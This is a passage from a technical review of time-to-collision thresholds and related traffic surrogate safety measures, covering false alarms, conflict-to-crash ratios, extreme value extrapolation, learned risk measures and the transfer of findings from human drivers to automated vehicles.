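Sensitivity is the share of dangerous encounters that the threshold catches, here 90% at four seconds and 60% at 1.5 seconds. Specificity is the share of harmless encounters that it leaves out, here 60% at four seconds and 95% at 1.5 seconds. Moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other. The dangerous encounter still missed at four seconds could be a pair of cars that crossed the same point a third of a second apart without being on a collision course, which no time-to-collision threshold would catch. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better measure or an additional one.

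Criticality Metrics rates the sensitivity of TTC as medium because a straight-line forecast may miss a critical situation. It rates the specificity as high because few harmless situations lead to a predicted collision. The high specificity rating is doubtful at a signalised intersection, where every normal stop behind a stationary car involves a predicted collision.

Nobody knows for certain which encounters were dangerous, and the standard used to label them can distort the result. Sapundzhi (2026) tested a collision-warning prototype on 2,844 dashcam sequences and obtained a false-alarm rate of 76% to 83%, depending on the settings. But the automated scoring counted any warning without a crash as false, and most of the clips showed near misses, in which a warning might have been useful to the driver.

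The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. A collision warning must come early enough for the driver to act, and an unnecessary one is only a nuisance. But too many unnecessary warnings defeat the purpose, so Regulation No. 131 requires manufacturers to avoid warnings that are too early or too frequent. In one of its tests, the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 m apart and must not sound a warning.

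Emergency braking needs a lower threshold because braking hard for no reason can cause a crash with the vehicle behind. Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, explains that these systems typically brake one to two seconds before the calculated crash, when the driver has not reacted. The driver can always overrule them, since the calculation may be wrong. At a closing speed of 80 km/h, avoiding the crash requires braking at 5.6 m/s² with two seconds left and at 11 m/s² with one second left, so a system that brakes only one second before the crash can reduce the impact but not prevent it.

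False alarms also depend on the road. The German transport ministry (BMV) reports that an investigation of emergency braking systems found no false warnings or false braking on motorways, apart from a few cases at construction sites. This result may not hold at intersections, because motorways have no crossing traffic or oncoming cars waiting to turn.

An engineer ranking sites cares more about the total count than about any single encounter, and needs a total large enough to distinguish real differences from chance. If encounters occur independently, a count of 25 typically varies by about 20% and a count of 400 by about 5%. A higher threshold includes more encounters, so it gives a steadier count from a short recording. Some false alarms are acceptable if they make up a similar share of the count at every site, but often they don't, because one site may have longer queues than another.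 An engineer with crash records can also choose the threshold whose counts best predict crashes.

A researcher comparing trajectory models can simulate more traffic instead of raising the threshold. Simulating 40,000 seconds instead of 4,000 would give about ten times as many rare encounters with little extra effort. This favours a low threshold, but even one of 1.5 seconds would include a gentle stop behind a queue in which TTC falls to 1.4 seconds, so the researcher should also use DRAC. *HERMES* notes that the evidence increasingly favours combining several measures over relying on one threshold. For vehicles following one another, requiring both a TTC under four seconds and a DRAC above 3 m/s² would exclude the gentle stop but include a car closing at 20 m/s with three seconds left.

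Selecting scenes for later inspection calls for a high threshold instead, because reviewers can discard harmless scenes afterwards but won't see the ones the search missed. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of searching a large database for critical highway situations, where the measure must catch as many as possible.

### Several thresholds or the whole distribution

A researcher who has stored the minimum TTC of every encounter does not have to choose one threshold. The simplest alternative is to plot the number of encounters whose minimum was at or below each TTC value. Readers can then find the count for any threshold and see whether two models' curves cross. Since models may handle different amounts of traffic, the curve should show encounters per vehicle or per hour.

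If there is no room for a curve, a table of counts at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 seconds gives much of the same information. Another option is to group encounters into severity bands, which make a few severe encounters easier to see among many mild ones. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, for example, maps crashes in red and conflicts with a TTC above zero and up to half a second in orange.

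A distribution of minimum TTC still doesn't distinguish a slow approach to a queue from a fast approach to crossing traffic when both have the same minimum TTC. Adding the closing speed, or plotting DRAC as well, separates them. Few encounters fall in the lowest part of the curve, so the researcher should repeat the simulation and show how much that part varies.

A count at a single threshold is still useful when the test conditions stay the same. If a team tests each new version of a model on the same traffic, with the same signal times and counting rules, a jump from 300 encounters to 1,000 is a reason to look for a fault. The team can name one threshold for the main comparison before the test, which stops a researcher from choosing whichever threshold makes a favoured model look best, and publish the full distribution alongside the count.

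## How well low time-to-collision predicts crashes

A model that produces fewer encounters below a time-to-collision threshold is safer only if those encounters are related to crashes. The oldest way to check this is to count conflicts at many sites and compare the counts with the sites' crash records.

### Conflict counts and crash records

Early comparisons of conflicts and crashes gave mixed results, according to the review by Davis and colleagues. Güttinger and Baguley each published graphs in 1984 in which crashes rose with conflicts. More comprehensive studies by Cooper (1984) and by Migletz and colleagues (1985) found that crashes rose with conflicts in some cases, fell in others, and had no relation to them in others.

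A weak correlation does not prove that conflicts are irrelevant. Hauer argued in 1982 that the relationship should take this form:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

Chance variation in the crash records weakens the correlation even if this ratio is constant, especially when the records are short. Suppose the expected number of crashes at a group of sites averages two a year, with a standard deviation of one, and conflicts are exactly proportional to expected crashes. Chance adds a variance of two to the variance of one between the sites, so the correlation between conflicts and one year's crashes is only 1/√3, or 0.58. With five years of records, it rises to 0.85.

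The equation is useful for prediction only if the ratio is stable, and it won't be if the count mixes mild and severe conflicts. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 with a minimum TTC under 1.5 seconds ends in a crash, but only one in a million between 1.5 and four seconds. The following numbers are invented:

| Site | Encounters under 1.5 s | Encounters from 1.5 to 4 s | Total under 4 s | Expected crashes |
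|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.011 |
| B | 200 | 500 | 700 | 0.021 |

Site B is nearly twice as dangerous. The count under 1.5 seconds reflects this, but the count under four seconds ranks the sites in the wrong order.

Some of the older evidence fits this explanation. Güttinger found a clear association between crashes and conflicts involving pedestrians when he counted only serious conflicts, in which someone reacted suddenly within about a metre of the other road user. Using their 1.5-second limit, Swedish researchers estimated roughly one crash per 100,000 conflicts at urban intersections. At rural intersections, they found they also had to consider speed. They eventually graded severity by TTC divided by closing speed, which is inversely proportional to the braking needed, so their scale resembled DRAC.

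In 2008, the FHWA tested SSAM, its conflict software, against crash records from 83 signalised intersections in British Columbia. The researchers simulated the morning peak at each intersection, used SSAM to count the conflicts, and compared the counts with the recorded crashes. Conflicts explained about 41% of the variation in crashes, while a conventional model based on traffic volume explained 68%. However, SSAM is meant for comparing layouts, and traffic volume can't distinguish between two layouts that carry the same traffic. The result also depends on the simulation, which produced too few conflicts between crossing vehicles.

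SSAM's standard limit is 1.5 seconds, as in the Swedish work, so neither result supports a count at four seconds. Recent work has moved towards lower limits and combined measures. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues that clustered TTC values and set the high-risk threshold at 1.15 seconds. Another 2024 study, by Igene and colleagues, combined modified TTC with indices of stopping distance and crash severity to predict how often rear-end crashes occur.

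### Extrapolating to a time-to-collision of zero

Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate crash frequency without crash records. They use the lowest observed TTC values to estimate how often TTC would reach zero, which is a crash. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

In the block maxima method, the analyst divides the recording into equal periods, such as hours, and keeps only the lowest TTC from each. The theory deals with highest values, so the analyst reverses the sign and works with x = −TTC. The hourly extremes should then approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

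G(x) = exp( −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) )

Here μ is the typical extreme, σ is the spread, and ξ is the shape, which determines how quickly the probability falls off towards zero TTC. The chance of at least one crash in an hour is 1 − G(0). Suppose the lowest TTC in an hour is typically about 1.6 seconds, so μ is −1.6, and σ is 0.3. The answer depends almost entirely on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Chance of a crash in an hour | Crashes a year, if every hour is alike |
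|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 207 | 42 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 2,042 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A few days of video would hardly be enough to tell these shapes apart. In the last row, the fitted distribution ends at a TTC of 0.1 seconds, so it rules out crashes. Davis and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which this happened with real data. Campbell and colleagues fitted such distributions to the distance between cars, TTC and the time available to react, using data from instrumented vehicles, and in all three the probability of a crash was zero.

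The peaks-over-threshold method makes better use of the data because it keeps every encounter below a chosen cut-off u, not only the lowest in each hour. If y is the amount by which an encounter's minimum TTC falls below the cut-off, then

P(shortfall greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Time-to-collision reaches zero in a crash, so the shortfall y equals the cut-off u. With a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, a σ of 0.3 and a ξ of −0.1, the probability of a crash is 0.5¹⁰, or about one per 1,000 encounters below the cut-off.

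The analyst uses the data to help choose this cut-off, calculating the average shortfall of the encounters below each candidate value. If the formula applies, this average changes in a straight line as the cut-off moves, and the estimate of ξ stays about the same. The analyst looks for the highest cut-off below which both conditions hold. A higher one would include ordinary encounters that follow a different pattern, while a much lower one would leave too few encounters for a reliable estimate. Such a cut-off can be well below four seconds: the 2025 study that used extreme value theory found a threshold of 1.57 seconds for ordinary TTC. Borsos and colleagues also used extreme value theory when they found that T2 needs stricter limits than TTC.

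The main weakness of this approach is its assumption that crashes are the far end of the same distribution as the observed encounters. Davis and colleagues express the problem by splitting driving into normal driving and close calls:

P(crash) = P(crash | normal) · P(normal) + P(crash | close call) · P(close call)

If the two conditional probabilities differ, a distribution fitted to normal driving generally can't predict crashes. For example, time-to-collision may fall below even a strict cut-off when drivers stop gently behind a queue, but thousands of such stops contain little information about a driver who never sees the queue.

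One remedy is to let the distribution change with conditions. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko let it vary with traffic flow, using post-encroachment times from video of intersections. Their predicted crash frequencies were consistent with the crash records at some of the intersections.

### Alarms before a crash becomes unavoidable

A crash record shows how many crashes a site had, but not whether TTC was low before each one. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, tested directly whether a measure raises an alarm while the driver can still avoid the crash.

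Their method replays a recorded trip. At each moment, the surrounding vehicles follow the paths they actually took over the next two seconds, and a program searches for any path the car under test could have taken without hitting them. The search considers only paths that tyre grip allows, and represents each vehicle as three overlapping circles. If no such path exists, the crash is unavoidable, and a good measure should have raised an alarm by then. Because the other vehicles' movements are known, applying this standard doesn't require predicting what their drivers would do.

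Yan and colleagues compared three measures. TTC and MPrISM both raised an alarm below one second, but MPrISM assumes that one other road user acts as dangerously as possible. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that the other vehicles keep their speed and heading while the car under test tries to avoid them. It finds the path that best balances clearance and gentle acceleration, and raises an alarm if that path requires at least 8 m/s².

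The data came from 5,050 simulated trips of 400 m on a straight three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. A learned driving program controlled the car under test. Yan and colleagues examined four of the simulated situations in which at least one measure failed, and added a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan:

| Situation | Crash? | TTC | PCM | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
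| Test car overtakes in the next lane | No | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another car moves into the next lane | No | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Another car cuts in | Yes | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| Both cars move into the same lane | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A car enters the roundabout without yielding | Yes | Missed | Alarm 0.5 s early | Alarm 0.7 s early |

Across all trips, MPrISM predicted the most crashes but raised more false alarms than the others. PCM predicted more crashes than TTC, and a similar share of its alarms were correct. TTC was the worst at distinguishing moments that needed an alarm from those that did not, even when the researchers required alarms half a second or a full second earlier.

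TTC performed poorly partly because of the formula used. The formula includes only a leading vehicle within 2 m of the test car's sideways position, so it leaves out a car that is cutting in or entering a roundabout. The researchers varied the limit from 0.1 to four seconds, but changing the limit can't help when the other vehicle is left out. A two-dimensional TTC might have detected the roundabout crash. The test is therefore a fair evaluation of car-following TTC but not of the general definition.

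Yan and colleagues counted every alarm on a trip without a crash as false, even if there was a near miss, because they saw no objective way to define one. But the simulation had one crash about every 40 km, while Svensson's figures put an average driver's accidents 150,000 km apart, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones by far more in real traffic. Yan, Feng and colleagues also assumed perfect sensors, according to their shorter account of the method, *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*.

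### Measures learned from ordinary driving

The limit can also depend on the situation. In 2023, Jiao and colleagues examined a critical TTC that varies with the direction and speed of approach. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) later replaced TTC with the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM).

GSSM measures how unusual a gap is for its context. A neural network learns from ordinary traffic how far apart road users keep at given speeds, directions and vehicle sizes. If F is the share of gaps in that context that are smaller than the present one, the score is

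GSSM = log₁₀[ ln 0.5 / ln(1 − F) ]

The expression in square brackets is the number of observations among which the present gap would have a 50% chance of being the smallest. The median gap scores zero. If only one gap in 1,000 is smaller, the number is 693 and the score is 2.8. Training the network requires no crash data, because the score extrapolates from normal driving.

For the test, Jiao and colleagues used a US study that recorded more than 3,300 volunteers' vehicles from 2010 to 2013. They reconstructed the vehicles' paths from radar and motion sensors and obtained 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes that were usable. The US study defined a near-crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre, not by a low TTC. For comparison, Jiao and colleagues took 3,777 safe periods with other vehicles from the same recordings. The GSSM version in this test was trained only on lane changes on German motorways.

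| Measure | Overall accuracy | Correct alarms when catching 90% of events | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.90 | 81% | 2.6 s |
| Emergency index | 0.84 | 54% | 2.3 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.82 | 80% | 2.8 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.82 | 67% | 2.8 s |
| Time advantage (a predicted PET) | 0.70 | 64% | 1.7 s |

The accuracy score is the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that were correct against the share of events caught. A perfect measure would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.41. Each measure's warning time is given for the limit at which that measure was most accurate.

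TTC did better here than in the simulated motorway test. If a warning system had to catch only 80% of events, 87% of its TTC alarms would be correct, compared with 89% for GSSM. The gap widened when the system had to catch nearly all events. TTC also gave slightly earlier warnings. These results support a link between low TTC and dangerous driving, but mostly with near-crashes, since only 4% of the events were crashes.

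The selection of events may have favoured GSSM. The original data do not identify the vehicle involved in each event, so Jiao and colleagues identified it by a vote among the measures and dropped events without a clear result. More of the votes came from versions of GSSM than from existing measures. Crossing and turning events made up only about 14% of the larger set from which they selected these events, so the figures apply better to car-following than to intersections.

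Li, Zhong and colleagues, a different group, repeated the comparison in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026), partly with the same reconstructed data. They tested two-dimensional TTC and GSSM on 100-Car, an older study of instrumented vehicles, and on only the crashes from the larger US study. They also trained a network to judge which of two moments is more dangerous. It learned, for example, that a moment just before a crash is more dangerous than an earlier one, and that a smaller gap is more dangerous than a larger one in otherwise identical conditions.

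| Measure | 100-Car: correct alarms when catching 90% | Crashes only: correct alarms when catching 90% | Crashes only: mean warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65% | 0% | 1.8 s |
| GSSM | 97% | 94% | 2.6 s |
| Li and colleagues' network | 99% | 94% | 6.0 s |

On the crash data, TTC also scored zero when it had to detect 80% of crashes. Probably no TTC limit detected that many, perhaps because the vehicles were not on a straight-line collision course until very late. TTC may therefore detect near-crashes, in which someone reacts to a visible danger, better than it detects crashes.

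Li and colleagues confirm that GSSM outperforms TTC, but they criticise GSSM's basic idea because how common a gap is does not necessarily show how safe it is. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, GSSM learns that short gaps are normal there. Jiao and colleagues assume only that a smaller gap means more risk within the same context. This assumption does not determine how risky a typical gap is in different contexts.

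Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental criticism of TTC in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*. They propose measuring evasive acceleration instead, which is the smallest constant change in the vehicles' relative motion, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. In one of their examples, a car slowed to let another merge at an intersection. Evasive acceleration peaked at 1.21 m/s² and was already falling when two-dimensional TTC reached its minimum of 1.64 seconds. A count based on minimum TTC would use that value, even though the conflict was almost over by then and a further 0.07 m/s² would have been enough to avoid contact. An instant later, TTC jumped to infinity.

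Cheng and colleagues compared evasive acceleration with other measures, including TTC and DRAC, on 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 ordinary conflicts from Germany, China and the United States. They compared values from 1.5 to 0.1 seconds before each crash with the worst value in each ordinary conflict. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, evasive acceleration scored 0.93 and the other measures scored between 0.46 and 0.87. When they set each alarm limit so that only 0.5% of values in ordinary conflicts would trigger an alarm, evasive acceleration gave warnings 120% to 267% earlier than the TTC-based measures. The crashes and ordinary conflicts came from different databases, so differences in recording or reconstruction may have made them easier to tell apart.

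TTC treats cars following each other at nearly equal speeds as safe. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure for this case that accounts for the follower's closing acceleration.

### How bad the crash would be

TTC does not measure how severe a collision would be, so an engineer who relies on it to prevent deaths may fix the wrong site.

Extended Delta-V, which Laureshyn and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds this missing information. Delta-V is the change in velocity that a vehicle undergoes in a crash, and crash researchers use it to predict injuries. If two vehicles stay together after the impact, the change for the first is

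Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · |v₁ − v₂|

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and v₁ and v₂ the velocities. The extended version first subtracts the speed that a driver could lose by braking in the time left. Suppose two cars approach stationary cars of the same mass, both with a TTC of 1.4 seconds, and the assumed braking is 4 m/s², which removes up to 5.6 m/s:

| Speed of approach | Speed left at impact | Delta-V |
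|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 14.4 m/s | 7.2 m/s |

If the second car were heading for a lorry ten times its mass, its Delta-V would be 13.1 m/s. The measure therefore excludes the gentle stop and gives more weight to collisions with heavy vehicles, which matters for pedestrians and cyclists.

Jiao and colleagues defend measures like TTC by arguing that every collision should be avoided, so a warning system should estimate how likely a collision is rather than how severe it would be. This makes sense for a system that has to decide whether to brake now, but is less convincing for an authority choosing between an intersection with frequent minor collisions and one with rare fatal crashes. However, Extended Delta-V does not measure likelihood on its own either, and its result depends on the assumed braking.

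### From human drivers to automated ones

Almost all the evidence linking conflicts to real crashes comes from human drivers. Davis and colleagues show why this matters with a simple causal model. Background conditions, such as speeds and distances, determine the smallest evasive action that would prevent a crash, and a crash happens if the driver does less than that. The ratio of crashes to conflicts therefore depends on the driver as well as the situation.

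Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 m/s with a TTC of two seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than a normal car can do, so a crash is nearly certain. An automated system that reacts in 0.35 seconds would need to brake at only 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. An automated car could therefore have more low-TTC encounters than a human driver and still crash less often.

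The ratio can also underestimate crashes. If the software does not recognise the vehicle ahead, it won't brake, and a TTC of four seconds will end in a crash as surely as a TTC of one second. Human drivers rarely fail in this way when they are looking at the road, so a ratio estimated from their conflicts would not include such failures, however many encounters it came from.

The physical part of the relationship holds across different kinds of driver, because the acceleration needed to avoid a collision depends on the vehicles' positions and movements. This is a reason to prefer DRAC and evasive acceleration to a fixed TTC limit when comparing kinds of driver, but these measures don't measure how often each kind takes the necessary action.

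A researcher could count low-TTC encounters and collisions in a long simulation of generated traffic and calculate their ratio for that model. The ratio would describe simulated crashes, which may have little to do with crashes on the road. Li and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they trained their network only on simulated traffic, in which a rule-based program controlled the cars. On real driving data, the network scored only about 0.20 for telling dangerous from safe driving while catching at least 90% of dangerous events, compared with 0.97 for the version trained on real events. Simulated data helped when the researchers had only a few real events, but added almost nothing once they had more.
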